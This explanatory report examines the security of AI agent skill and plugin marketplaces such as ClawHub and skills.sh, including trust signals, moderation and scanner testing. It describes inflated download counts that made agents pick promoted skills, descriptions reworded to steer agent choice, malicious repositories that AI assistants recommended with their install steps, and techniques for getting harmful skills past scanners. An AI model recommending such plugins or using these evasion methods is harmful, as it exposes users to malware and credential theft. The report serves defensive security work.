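A network limit would not have stopped postmark-mcp either, because the secret copies left through Postmark, the one service the plugin had to reach. The agent's confirmation screen might not have helped, since the server added the extra recipient after the agent passed it the message. A marketplace can catch this by running each new version against a mock email service and comparing the message the agent requested with the one the server sends. Companies that use such a plugin can check their email logs for unexpected recipients, as Koi advised postmark-mcp's users.

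## Popularity, badges and search ranking as evidence of safety

A marketplace search often returns several plugins advertised for the same task, whether a user or an agent acting for the user runs it. Anyone who does not read the files has to choose based on the listing. OpenClaw advises ClawHub users to consider downloads, stars and other "trust signals" before they install anything, but most of these signals are not directly related to whether a plugin is harmful.

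| Signal | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads on ClawHub | How often someone fetched the package | Whether they were different people, and whether they kept it |
| Installs on skills.sh | Anonymous installs, with repeats removed hourly | Who installed the skill |
| GitHub stars | How many accounts bookmarked a repository | Which of the repository's skills they liked, if any |
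| "Verified" mark | Whatever the marketplace checked before awarding it | Everything else |
| Passed scan | One scanner found no serious problem in the files it read | Linked pages, later changes and the scanner's misses |
| Search position | How well a listing matches the search, often combined with its popularity | Safety |

Popularity figures from different marketplaces are not comparable. Pandey and colleagues had star counts for skillsmp.com and download counts for ClawHub, so they had to analyse the two marketplaces separately.

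### Whether popular plugins are safer

Popular plugins could be safer because more people have had the chance to notice a problem, but few users leave any public sign that they looked. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, collected all 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub on 22 June 2026. About 78 per cent had neither a star nor a comment. Half had 515 downloads or fewer, while the most downloaded tenth accounted for 47 per cent of all downloads.

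Xiong and Zhang also tested whether seven simple features, including downloads, stars and the number of versions, predicted which skills would still be listed three weeks later. None did so consistently. Skills with more downloads were more likely to remain in the catalogue as a whole, but among skills created before late March, those with more downloads were more likely to disappear. This is only an indirect test of safety, since publishers also withdraw harmless skills, and 97.5 per cent of all skills remained.

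Rotifer, which promotes its own trust rating for skills, looked at the 50 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub and found that 17 (34 per cent) were flagged "suspicious". ClawHub's judge flagged 38 per cent of the whole catalogue in May. With only 50 skills in the sample, the difference could easily be chance, so popular skills were not clearly less likely to be flagged. *SkillProbe* (2026) likewise found little connection between a skill's download volume on ClawHub and its security.

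### Inflated download counts

In late January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, published a skill on ClawHub, then called ClawdHub. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that the skill was named "What Would Elon Do" and contained a backdoor he had made harmless. According to The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, he raised its download count to more than 4,000. That was about eight times the median that Xiong and Zhang recorded in June. The marketplace did not limit the rate of downloads or check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly. The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before O'Reilly ended the experiment.

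By March ClawHub limited the rate of downloads and ignored repeats within an hour. But its developers had mistakenly left open to the public another way to raise the download count, which had neither protection. *Hijacking trust* describes how researchers at the security company Silverfort used it to push their own skill to the top of its category. Users' agents then ran the skill about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities. The skill sent back only the user's name and the computer's network name. OpenClaw fixed the fault within 24 hours of Silverfort's report on 16 March.

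Both demonstrations show that outsiders could set a skill's download count, but not how many people installed the skills because of it. Neither O'Reilly nor Silverfort published an identical skill with an honest count for comparison, and Silverfort's 3,900 runs may include many by the same users. A marketplace can prevent this kind of fault by calculating the displayed count from its record of accepted downloads, so that no other part of its software can raise it.

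Publishers on skills.sh tried to inflate their install counts within days of its launch, according to Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*. Vercel now has an AI agent look for unnatural patterns in the install data, such as far more installs per user than usual or a surge that no public mention of the skill explains. A person confirms or dismisses each finding, and the penalty ranges from a reduced count to removal from the leaderboard. A company that installs a skill on hundreds of new computers could produce the same pattern, so human confirmation matters to honest publishers.

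### Bought and borrowed stars

GitHub stars have been sold on a black market for years. For *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one repository and then went quiet, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within a short period. They found 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that had probably run a campaign to get them. In the worst month, July 2024, repositories with such campaigns made up about a sixth of all those that gained at least 50 stars. The stars remain "suspected" because outsiders cannot see private data such as network addresses. But GitHub had deleted 90 per cent of the repositories with suspected campaigns by January 2025, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample.

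Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that they probably spread malware. Among the repositories still online, AI projects, including academic work and start-up products, were the largest group apart from spam and phishing. So publishers with a real product buy stars too. The stars do them little good, because they attracted extra attention for less than two months and were a liability afterwards. That is long enough for an attacker, who may need only a few days before someone reports the malware.

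A publisher can also make a skill look popular by getting it into a collection that already has many stars. Stars belong to the repository, so the new skill appears with the collection's full count, as AIR's test skill did when a collection with about 36,000 stars accepted it. A marketplace that displays stars can label them as the repository's and show how many skills share them.

Advertising is harder to deal with. The people who found AIR's skill through Instagram were real users, so removing fake accounts from the install count would not exclude them. Honest publishers advertise too. Even an accurate install count shows only that a publisher reached people.

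### How agents choose

An agent that searches ClawHub chooses among the results by name, summary and score, and a skill's score rises with its downloads. When Silverfort's researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked the one they had promoted and explained that this skill had the highest score. The agent had relied on the marketplace's ranking and had not checked the skill independently.

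The publisher's wording also affects which skills agents choose. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, found that agents chose a reworded skill over a functionally equivalent original in 77.6 per cent of paired trials. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* likens a description written to look as relevant as possible to an inflated rating, except that it targets the model instead of the user. Honest publishers also want agents to find their skills, so a marketplace cannot treat a well-written description as a sign of bad faith.

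Agents can also recommend plugins that are barely popular. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes more than 800 GitHub repositories that posed as skills or MCP servers and delivered malware that steals passwords. Island, which sells a browser for companies, asked Gemini for a free MCP server for Walmart. Gemini's first recommendation was one of the malicious repositories, which had five stars. ChatGPT called the same repository the best place to start when given the same request. When asked for a different kind of skill, Claude Code recommended a harmless one but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation instructions. In other runs, it inspected the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it. Island reports a few examples but no failure rate, and narrow requests like these may leave an agent few genuine options.

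Catalogue listings made the repositories look more established. Island found more than 600 listings for them on sites such as LobeHub, Glama and MCP Market, but could not tell whether publishers had submitted the listings or the sites had copied them automatically. Some listings reproduced the attacker's documentation, including the download link. Catalogues that index GitHub automatically can mark each listing as unreviewed, in a form that both people and agents can read.

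### What "verified" and "passed" mean

"Verified" means different things in different places. On ClawHub, according to Rotifer, the badge shows that the author is real, not that the code is safe. Anthropic uses it for plugins that have had an extra quality and safety review. ClawKit, an independent catalogue, labels O'Reilly's skill "Official Verified" in its listing *What Would Elon Do?*. The skill's documentation now presents it as a security demonstration. A badge that names the check, such as "publisher's identity confirmed", would be harder to misunderstand.

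On ClawHub, "Pass" means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk. ClawHub's *skill-usage* (2026), for example, passed on 1 May with three findings. The audit states that ClawScan did not run the skill, and advises users to check that they trust the separate package the skill installs. By contrast, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *openclaw-docs* (2026), an audit on skills.sh, gives its result as "Risk Level: SAFE". That may be fair for a skill that contains only instructions and templates, but users could easily read "SAFE" as a guarantee.

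Vercel's automated review of skills.sh checks whether a user could tell what a skill will do by reading it, so it flags unreadable code and unexplained downloads. A skill that openly does something unwise could therefore be rated safe. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, Vercel removes a skill from the directory only if it fails every partner's audit. Scanners seldom agree, so few skills are likely to be removed this way. Vercel does hide skills flagged as malicious from the leaderboard and search, and it shows audit results before installation, according to its *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*.

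In Xiong and Zhang's study, two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. They decided which skills raised a concern that deserved human review, whether about malware, privacy or money. After weighting the sample to represent the 276 skills it came from, Xiong and Zhang estimated that 24 per cent of the skills no scanner had flagged still raised such a concern. ClawHub's language-model scanner caught 61 per cent of the skills with a concern and wrongly flagged 19 per cent of the others.

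If the same rates applied to malware and 0.3 per cent of skills were malicious, about one skill in 330 would be malicious before the scan, and about one in 680 among those that passed. A pass would roughly halve the risk, which is useful but much less than "safe" suggests. The real reduction could be larger or smaller, because the 276 skills were not a random sample of ClawHub and malware may be easier for a scanner to detect than other concerns.

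### Whether a badge makes users less careful

A badge does harm if it persuades users to skip a check they would otherwise have made. This harm does not affect users who never check anything. The demonstrations on ClawHub cannot be used to tell the two groups apart, because nobody recorded what users read before installing.

O'Reilly argues that users stop reading permission requests after seeing many of them, as people did with security prompts on Windows Vista. If he is right, users might also ignore a badge that appears on nearly every listing, which is different from relying on it too much.

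A marketplace could test whether a badge replaces users' own judgement. It could create a harmless plugin with a visible warning sign, such as a note-taking tool that asks for access to the user's bank, and give it a truthful scan result. Half of the visitors would see a "Pass" badge, and the other half would see a dated list of what the scanner had and had not examined. If more people in the badge group installed the plugin without opening the audit, the badge would be replacing their judgement. Comparing install rates for ordinary plugins would not show this, because a good badge should make people more willing to install good plugins.

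### Better signals

Counting distinct accounts makes install counts harder to inflate. OpenClaw's *Telemetry* explains that ClawHub's install count, which is separate from its download count, includes each logged-in user only once per skill. Faking 4,000 installs would therefore take 4,000 accounts. This is still possible, since He and colleagues found about 301,000 accounts in fake-star campaigns. Most of those accounts did almost nothing except give stars, so a marketplace could give more weight to users with a verified identity or a varied history. The count would still miss users who are not logged in or have switched off reporting, so a skill popular with privacy-conscious users would look less popular than it is. ClawHub also does not subtract uninstalls.

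Publisher history can include the account's age, its other plugins, any that the marketplace removed, and changes of ownership like the one that preceded the event-stream theft. Xiong and Zhang warn against combining these facts into a permanent trust score. Publishers would start to tailor their behavior to the score, and the relationships it relies on can reverse within months, as the one between downloads and continued listing did. Listing the facts separately lets a user see that a publisher is new without treating newness as a fault.

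For scan results, Xiong and Zhang recommend showing the version examined, the type and date of the review, and whether a person or a program carried it out. They also recommend marking missing results as unknown instead of clean. The log-summarising skill that links to a setup guide might have this notice:

*Version 1.2, scanned on 4 May by static analysis and a language-model judge. Not run. The setup guide on the publisher's website was not examined.*

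An agent can also use a notice like this, for example by refusing to follow the setup guide until someone has checked it. A plain "Pass" would give the agent no reason to refuse.

Ranking is the hardest signal to repair, because a search engine has to match the user's words against text that publishers mostly write. A marketplace can limit the use of publishers' descriptions to deciding which plugins are relevant, then order those plugins by evidence the publisher did not write, such as distinct installs and results on standard test tasks. It can also replace the descriptions shown to agents with its own short summaries in a uniform format. Publishers would still have some influence over these summaries, which have to come from the plugins' contents, but much less than over advertisements written for the agent.

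GitHub's Trending page offers some evidence that ranking can resist manipulation. In records covering five programming languages, only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns appeared on the page. According to He and colleagues, this suggests that GitHub's method filters out most superficial popularity.

Ranking by installs and test results favours plugins that already have users, so a marketplace would need to reserve some places in its rankings for new ones and label them as new. An employer can avoid this problem by letting its agents choose only from a catalogue it has reviewed, as Island recommends.

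## Acting on a verdict: blocking, appeals and removal

Once the scanners and the judge have finished, the marketplace lists a clean plugin, but blocks downloads of a malicious one and may suspend its publisher. The suspicious verdict is the hardest to act on. In May 2026, ClawHub gave it to 37.8 per cent of its skills.

### The suspicious class

According to Koc and colleagues, unclear disclosure, excessive permissions, risky defaults or conflicting scanner results can lead to a suspicious verdict. Neither VirusTotal nor static analysis had found anything in 77.2 per cent of suspicious skills. SkillSpector alone had warned about 56.3 per cent, and no scanner had warned about the other 20.9 per cent. The publishers of those 5,333 skills cannot learn what to fix from the scanners' reports, because the verdict came from ClawScan's own reading.

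Most of these verdicts concern how much power a skill has and how openly its publisher describes that power. The OpenClaw maintainer's Roku remote control, for example, could take commands through Telegram and a local channel, without clear limits on who could send them. The maintainer meant no harm, but users would want to know about this fault, and a marketplace that exempted trusted publishers would miss it. By contrast, ClawScan rated a health-tracking skill clean although SkillSpector had given it the maximum risk score of 100. The skill handles biometric data and account access, as anyone installing it would expect, but a marketplace that blocked every high score would block it too.

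Stronger evidence can also lead to an intermediate verdict. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that had a VirusTotal detection and text typical of attempts to override an agent's instructions, yet ClawHub kept it at "suspicious" until a person could review it. In February VirusTotal reported that many of the skills it rated dangerous had poor security practices or outright vulnerabilities rather than malicious intent.

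ClawHub has too many suspicious skills for people to review them all. At five minutes each, its 25,504 suspicious skills would take more than 2,100 hours, about a year's work for one person. If only a tenth of the publishers appealed, the reviews would take that person about five weeks. OpenClaw has since divided this middle category into "Review", for releases that may well be legitimate, and "Warn", for high-impact concerns. A marketplace with few reviewers can start with the "Warn" releases.

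Tessl, another skill catalogue, lists *clawhub-moderation*, which contains the instructions that ClawHub staff give an agent for banning users and deleting skills. The listing carries a high risk rating from Snyk and advice not to use the skill without reviewing it. The warning is reasonable for a tool with that much power, and it is not evidence about the moderators' honesty.

### How honest publishers respond

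iret77, the publisher of Clawsy, removed code from the package to try to clear a flag marking it as suspicious. Clawsy is a Mac companion app for OpenClaw that can capture the screen and use the camera. In *False positive*, a request on ClawHub's issue tracker, iret77 explains that an earlier version included scripts that changed OpenClaw's settings and restarted part of it. The publisher considered these scripts legitimate but "indistinguishable from malicious behavior by automated scanning". An earlier request describes moving the installation scripts to the project's public GitHub repository. The next version contained only two text files, and iret77 asked ClawHub to clear the flag because the package had no executable code.

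The new package no longer contained the removed components, but the installation process still fetched them from GitHub. Users would get much the same software, but ClawHub's scanners would check less of it, and the publisher could change the fetched components without a new submission. The publisher disclosed this, so there is no reason to suspect bad faith. ClawHub created the incentive because, according to the publisher, it had promised in its changelog that a clean VirusTotal rescan would automatically clear an outdated flag. A marketplace should clear a flag only when the publisher has removed or explained the behaviour behind it, and should scan whatever the new version fetches.

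OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits installers that download and run code unless reviewers can clearly inspect it. An open repository partly meets that requirement, but the marketplace also needs a fixed copy of the code it inspected.

Other changes do help users. In April, ClawHub rated a plugin-building skill as suspicious because it offered to publish to GitHub without declaring the tools or credentials this required, according to ClawHub's *Plugin Publisher* (2026). If the publisher declares them, users can see that they would be giving the skill access to their GitHub accounts.

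Documentation is harder to judge. ClawHub flagged a skill that helps people read OpenClaw's manuals, partly because its text matched a pattern associated with overriding an agent's instructions. According to the audit, such a match can be a false positive in documentation. Alfred and Bob found the same problem with skills that quoted an attack to warn against it. A publisher who deletes the warning may get a better score, but the agent then loses useful advice. In such cases the marketplace has to correct the rule, since nothing is wrong with the skill.

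| Publisher's response | Effect on users | What the marketplace can do |
|---|---|---|
| Declare permissions and credentials | They can see what access they are giving | Clear the finding if the declaration matches the files |
| Remove a permission the plugin doesn't need | A mistake or an attack does less damage | Clear the finding |
| Split off the powerful features into a second plugin | Safer for people who install only the basic one | Review both and show that they are related |
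| Move code out of the package | The same code may run with less checking | Scan the outside code and keep a copy |
| Reword a misleading description | They know better what to expect | Compare the new wording with what the plugin does |
| Delete a security warning that matched a rule | The agent loses a safeguard | Correct the rule |

ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, a guide from spring 2026, says publishers can also attach a note telling ClawScan why a skill does something unusual, such as using the network. Dishonest publishers can use the note too, so ClawScan should treat it as a claim to check against the files. ClawHub took this approach when it audited a pre-publication checking tool whose package included the publisher's own safety report and a request to change the tool's status from "Suspicious" to "Safe". The audit found nothing deceptive in the request but advised users not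 to treat the report as independent approval.

Some publishers may leave after a suspicious verdict. An operator can estimate how many by comparing the share who never release anything again after such a verdict with the share who stop after a clean one.

### Appeals on ClawHub

Under an earlier OpenClaw guide, *Security + Moderation*, owners could request a new scan, and some could also appeal by explaining what they had changed or why the flag was wrong. A rescan is a poor substitute for an appeal because it may repeat the original mistake. Verdicts also sometimes change between scans, so a publisher can keep requesting rescans until the result improves. A marketplace can limit rescans of unchanged files and send further requests to a person.

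OpenClaw now emails publishers when a scan finds a version malicious. They can download the stored results for that version, fix the problem and submit a new one. Owners can also see diagnostics for their hidden listings, and people who have lost access to their accounts can use an appeal form. Scan results give attackers information too, but honest publishers need to know what to fix. It is usually enough to tell them the file, the passage and the type of concern, without revealing scores or thresholds.

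A false positive does more harm when the penalty covers a publisher's whole account. In spring 2026, if ClawHub's static analysis tool flagged one skill as malicious, ClawHub automatically hid all of that publisher's skills, and future releases started out hidden. A false positive in one of the science library's 163 skills would have hidden the other 162 as well. An administrator could lift the hold after recording a reason. According to OpenClaw's later audit guide, static findings only give ClawScan context and don't block anything by themselves.

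The staff instructions on Tessl require a written reason for every ban, restoration or removal, and the system logs these actions. Moderators can withdraw a single version and leave an earlier safe one available, which limits the damage to a publisher who made one bad release. When staff reverse a ban, the skills it had hidden return, but the publisher's access tokens stay invalid, so an honest publisher who automates releases has to set up new ones.

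### From report to takedown

Published cases give very different removal times, partly because researchers started counting at different points.

| Case | Start of the count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fake ClawHub tool, February 2026 | Discovery by Snyk | Removed the next day, after 7,743 downloads |
| 157 skills on two catalogues | Report to the catalogues | 147 (93.6%) removed within 30 days |
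| Paperclip clones on skills.sh | Report by Zenity Labs | Removed within 12 hours |
| Oversized skill on ClawHub | Public description by JFrog in March | Still available in mid-May |

The first row comes from Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* and the second from Liu and colleagues, who regard the removals as independent confirmation that their classifications were correct. This is reasonable to a point, since the catalogue operators reviewed the reports and may have had user complaints and download records. But an operator may also remove a skill because it trusts the researchers, so the 93.6 per cent measures operators' cooperation as well as the accuracy of the classifications.

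ClawHub removed the oversized skill only after Unit 42 reported it directly. Reports from ordinary users can work faster. According to Snyk's *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* (2026), ClawHub began automatically hiding any skill with more than three reports until someone could review it. Four accounts could therefore hide a competitor's skill. The rule is fair only if a review follows quickly and people who file false reports lose the ability to trigger it.

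### Copies that come back

On the day ClawHub removed the fake tool, Snyk found a renamed version with nearly 100 installs. Two days later, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that eight of their 76 confirmed malicious skills were still available. Four accounts had published the eight, and two came from the account behind the removed tool. ClawHub had removed the tool but left the account active. Checking the account's other skills would have found both.

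Banning the account would not have been enough either, because a publisher can return with another one. Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted by Snyk, said clones of removed skills often appear within hours. OpenClaw's rules forbid rotating accounts to get around a ban and repeatedly uploading removed content without fixing it. To enforce these rules, the marketplace has to keep the files it removes and compare their text, links and installation steps with those of new submissions. Since honest publishers also resubmit corrected skills, a match should go to a reviewer, who can check whether the harmful part is gone.

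Copies of removed skills also survive elsewhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found four malicious skills in a GitHub repository, one with the same name as the fake Google skill that Snyk described on ClawHub. On 29 March, almost eight weeks after ClawHub removed the fake skill, Snyk (2026) failed a skill with the same name on skills.sh. It was probably a copy, because its instructions pointed to the same kinds of download, a password-protected archive on GitHub and a script on a text-sharing site. Catalogues that index GitHub can also relist a skill that another marketplace has deleted, because its source remains public.

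### Plugins already on users' computers

Deleting a listing prevents new installations but does not remove existing ones. Rotifer reports that the most-downloaded skill on ClawHub had 311,000 downloads before ClawHub stopped offering it for download. The reason for the withdrawal is unclear, but any copies on users' computers would have remained.

Uninstalling the skill may not end the attack. Unit 42 found that some of the February "auto-updater" skills created scheduled tasks that kept the attackers' connection to the computer open after the user removed the skill. A user may also have given away passwords and access keys that still work. Snyk advised anyone who had followed the fake tool's instructions to assume that the computer was compromised.

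### A workable procedure

Suppose a scan of a new version of the log-summarising skill finds that its script sends logs to an outside address. A marketplace could handle the case as follows:

1. It hides that version, keeps the last approved one available, and holds the publisher's other plugins only if a person confirms malice. The initial finding could have an innocent explanation, such as a backup feature that the publisher forgot to describe.
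2. It sends the publisher written reasons that identify the script, the address and the mismatch with the description. The publisher can then correct the description, remove the transfer or dispute the finding.
3. It sends any appeal to a person who did not make the original decision. That reviewer looks at the files and where the data goes before reading the publisher's explanation.
4. It decides appeals against a block within two working days, and appeals against a warning within a week. If it misses the second deadline, it replaces "suspicious" with a plain statement of what the plugin can do. A missed deadline should never release a plugin with a malware finding, so those appeals go to a senior reviewer.
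5. If the reviewer confirms malice, it notifies everyone known to have installed the version. ClawHub already counts installs by logged-in users, so it could contact them. The notice should explain what the plugin did, which credentials to replace and how to look for scheduled tasks it may have left behind.
6. It adds the version to a signed list of withdrawn plugins, which agents check regularly and use to disable matching copies. This reaches users who were not logged in, without telling the marketplace who they are. A wrong entry could switch off thousands of working plugins at once, so two people should approve each one, and agents should disable the files without deleting them, which also preserves evidence.
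7. It alerts other marketplaces and the site that hosts the source. The alert includes the files' fingerprints, the outside address, the evidence and whether a person confirmed the finding. Each recipient searches by content as well as by name, and the first marketplace sends a correction if a later appeal succeeds.

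## Testing whether the vetting works

Honest publishers complain when a marketplace blocks a harmless plugin, so an operator hears about at least some of its false positives. It hears about an approved malicious plugin only if a victim or a researcher notices. To learn how many malicious plugins get through, an operator has to test its scanners on plugins that people have already classified, and then examine a sample of what the marketplace approved. A company can run the same kind of test on a scanner before buying it.

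### Who decides which samples are malicious

Another scanner's verdicts are the easiest labels to get for a test set, but a scanner tested against them gains points for repeating the other's mistakes and loses points for catching what the other missed. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public collections of skills and did not treat ClawHub's automated verdicts as proof of malice. It accepted 2,251 of 48,217 candidates for its set of harmless skills, and set aside those whose only evidence was a clean scan.

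Human reviewers also disagree about which skills are malicious. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, rechecked the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious and agreed on only 95. They judged 34 of the others harmless and the rest either risky without bad intent or unclear. By their count, the malicious share that Liu and colleagues measured would fall from 0.16 to 0.10 per cent. Under the original labels, a scanner that correctly passed the 34 harmless skills would have been marked as missing 34 malicious ones.

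An operator can have two people label each sample, using its files and a record of a test run, before they see any scanner's verdict. Disputed cases belong in a separate group. Yang and colleagues left them out, which makes their test easier than a real marketplace. Copies also need removing, because a scanner that recognises one template would otherwise get credit for it many times. Removing duplicates cut one collection that Yang and colleagues used from 703 malicious skills to 193.

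### What recall, precision and the false-positive rate hide

Recall is the share of malicious plugins that a scanner catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Yang and colleagues measured both on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The last column of the table recalculates precision for a catalogue in which 0.3 per cent of skills are malicious, the share ClawHub's judge found in May. Skill-vetter is a community tool that marketplaces do not use. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

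| Scanner and language model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.3% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static rules, no model | 7.4% | 0% | 100% | Unknown |
| Cisco's scanner, Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 88.9% | 2% |
| SkillSpector, GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 86.4% | 1% |
| A.I.G, GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 93.8% | 3% |
| Skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 95.7% | 4% |
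| Skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | 82.2% | 1% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 0.3% |

A scanner with high recall can still raise many false alarms, as the last row shows. ClawHub's static rules had perfect precision, never flagging a harmless skill, but they missed 820 of the 886 malicious ones. ClawHub uses these rules only to inform ClawScan's judge, which Yang and colleagues did not test. Precision falls sharply when malware is rare, as the last column shows.

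A vetting system with a low false-positive rate can still miss malicious plugins. The measured rate can also be low because the test was too small, as with the 100 popular skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues used. When a test of *n* harmless plugins produces no false alarms, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. For the static rules, that limit is about 0.5 per cent. To show that its rate is below 0.1 per cent, an operator has to test at least 3,000 harmless plugins.

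The choice of language model matters as much as the choice of scanner. Switching skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 raised its recall by less than two points but increased its false-positive rate almost fivefold. Operators should therefore repeat the whole test whenever they or their vendor change the model.

### New samples and different kinds of harm

A scanner's developers usually know the public collections, so a fair test needs malicious plugins that appeared after the scanner's last update. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test of simple text classifiers, using collections kept out of the training data. Their best classifier wrongly flagged 9 per cent of harmless skills from familiar collections and 62 per cent from unfamiliar ones, where it still caught 96 per cent of the malicious skills. It had apparently learned how particular collections are written and tended to flag anything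 written differently.

The harmless skills in the test set therefore need to be chosen as carefully as the malicious ones. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that led to false positives, and 36 per cent concerned access to credentials or to files and settings on the user's computer. Nearly half of those flagged ordinary use of a service, the same kind of mistake the science library's maintainers documented. A test set with few harmless skills that use credentials will make a scanner look more precise than it is.

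Results also need breaking down by type of harm. In one collection, the malicious skills give their instructions in plain language instead of code. Cisco's scanner caught 7.5 per cent of them with its rules alone, compared with 36.1 per cent of all the malicious skills in the study. With a language model added, it caught 96.8 per cent. An overall average would hide the rules' weakness from an operator whose catalogue is mostly prose.

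Each type needs enough examples to support a conclusion. If a scanner catches 18 of 20 skills that steal credentials, its true recall for that type could be from about 70 to 97 per cent.

### Adversa's comparison with flagging everything

Adversa AI, which sells security services and builds its own scanner, got a malicious skill past all eight open-source scanners it tested. It also ran seven of them on 7,797 skills, of which 4,000 were harmless, and reported that none did better than flagging every skill.

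The comparison uses F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A scanner that flagged every skill would have an F1 of 0.655, higher than the 0.551 of the best real scanner. Its recall would be 100 per cent because it would catch every malicious skill. Its precision would be 48.7 per cent because 3,797 of the 7,797 skills were malicious.

Flagging every skill scored well only because nearly half the skills in the test were malicious. If only 0.3 per cent were malicious, it would score 0.006, and Cisco's scanner would score 0.022 with the recall and false-positive rate that Adversa measured. The ratio of recall to false-positive rate doesn't depend on the share of skills that are malicious. By this measure, Cisco's scanner was 3.8 times as likely to flag a malicious skill as a harmless one, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector was 2.1 times as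 likely. Four other scanners had ratios between 0.96 and 1.12, so their flags barely distinguished malicious skills from harmless ones. The seventh scanner flagged nothing.

Adversa discloses several faults in the test. About 13 per cent of the malicious samples were empty folders, which no scanner could recognise as malicious, though flagging everything still counted as catching them. Without these folders, the gap narrows to about 0.62 against 0.58, assuming the scanners flagged none of them. Most of the harmless samples also contained a file that no malicious sample had, which could have helped any scanner that read it.

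The most important limit of Adversa's test is that it switched off the scanners' language models. On the skills that Yang and colleagues used, where flagging everything would score 0.75, Cisco's scanner scored 0.50 and SkillSpector 0.64 with rules alone. With a language model, Cisco's scored at least 0.89 and SkillSpector at least 0.79. Adversa's result is a good reason not to rely on rules alone, but it doesn't show that every scanner is worse than none. A language model doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the smaller test by Truong-Le and colleagues, Cisco's scanner flagged more harmless skills with a small model than without one.

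A scanner's false-positive rate can depend heavily on which harmless samples are used to test it. Hackmyagent, the scanner that led one public leaderboard, flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless samples there, but a slightly later version flagged 44 per cent of Adversa's 4,000 harmless ones. The leaderboard used short configuration files and brief texts, whereas real skills are often long documents that mention credentials and outside addresses.

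### Trail of Bits' test and the vendors' positions

In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026), Trail of Bits reports getting harmful skills past the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh. The company made only four skills, so its test shows that the scanners can fail but not how often they do.

Trail of Bits also contributed stricter format checks to Cisco's scanner, which reject files the scanner cannot read, and extended its code analysis to JavaScript and TypeScript. It called the improvement limited because a harmful skill can still pass the format checks. It mainly advises installing skills only from curated collections, and it maintains one itself.

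No vendor appears to have answered either test directly. Adversa posted two of the faults it found to the projects' public issue trackers and published its findings without waiting for a response. Cisco's documentation already warned that a clean result does not guarantee a skill is safe, according to VPN Central's *Trail of Bits says AI skill scanners from ClawHub, Cisco, and skills.sh*. Snyk, which supplies one of the scanners on skills.sh, argues that no list of forbidden patterns can cover everything a person might write in ordinary language.

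OpenClaw came closest to replying to Trail of Bits' report. Three weeks after the report, it was offering its scanning software as an open tool, to make ClawHub's checks "visible and improvable". OpenClaw's guide to the tool, *ClawScan* (2026), uses one of Trail of Bits' test skills as its worked example. In the sample output, Cisco's scanner finds nothing wrong and SkillSpector recommends caution. Researchers who find malicious skills on ClawHub can report them privately and propose changes to the scanner's set-up. OpenClaw tests accepted proposals against part of SkillTrustBench, a public benchmark. Publishers can study those samples too, so OpenClaw would also need a private set to tell whether a change helps with anything new.

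### Publishers who can keep trying

A test score measures how a scanner handles each package once, but a publisher can revise a rejected package and submit it again. Suppose a scanner catches 95 per cent of malicious packages, and each revised version has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is then 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. A publisher who learns from each rejection may need only a few versions, but a scanner that detects the underlying behaviour may reject them all.

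Adversa's own scanner missed three attacks from a fixed test set. When testers adapted their attacks to the scanner, 178 of 191 got past it, a detection rate of 6.8 per cent. A round of fixes raised the rate to 48.2 per cent. Two of the six underlying causes were changes that Adversa had made earlier to reduce false positives, so an operator should repeat the malicious half of its test after every such change.

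A limit on resubmission works best if it counts versions of the same plugin, whichever account submits them. After a third blocked version, for example, the marketplace could send the whole series to a reviewer, who would see what the publisher changed and what stayed the same. An honest publisher struggling with a confusing rule would also reach a person sooner.

The limit covers only attempts the marketplace can see. Anyone can run an open scanner privately, and OpenClaw's tool includes a setup that matches ClawHub's. A marketplace therefore also needs checks that nobody can test against in advance.

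A marketplace can hold some checks in reserve, such as a second language model or a sandbox run with unannounced tasks, and apply them to a random share of approved plugins a few days after listing. The share that fails estimates how much the ordinary checks miss. A reviewer should confirm each failure before the marketplace acts, because instant automatic rejections would let publishers learn the reserve checks as they learn the ordinary ones.

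A marketplace can find some vetting failures in its own records of near-misses. Yang and colleagues read the reports behind 1,243 cases in which scanners using a language model missed a harmful skill. They tried three models, so some skills are counted more than once. In 934 cases (75 per cent), the scanner had noticed the harmful behaviour but rated it too low to block or dismissed it on review. Logging every dismissed finding would give reviewers too much to read, since SkillSpector reports something on 91 per cent of ClawHub's skills. A list of plugins that passed soon after the marketplace blocked a similar version would be shorter and more useful.

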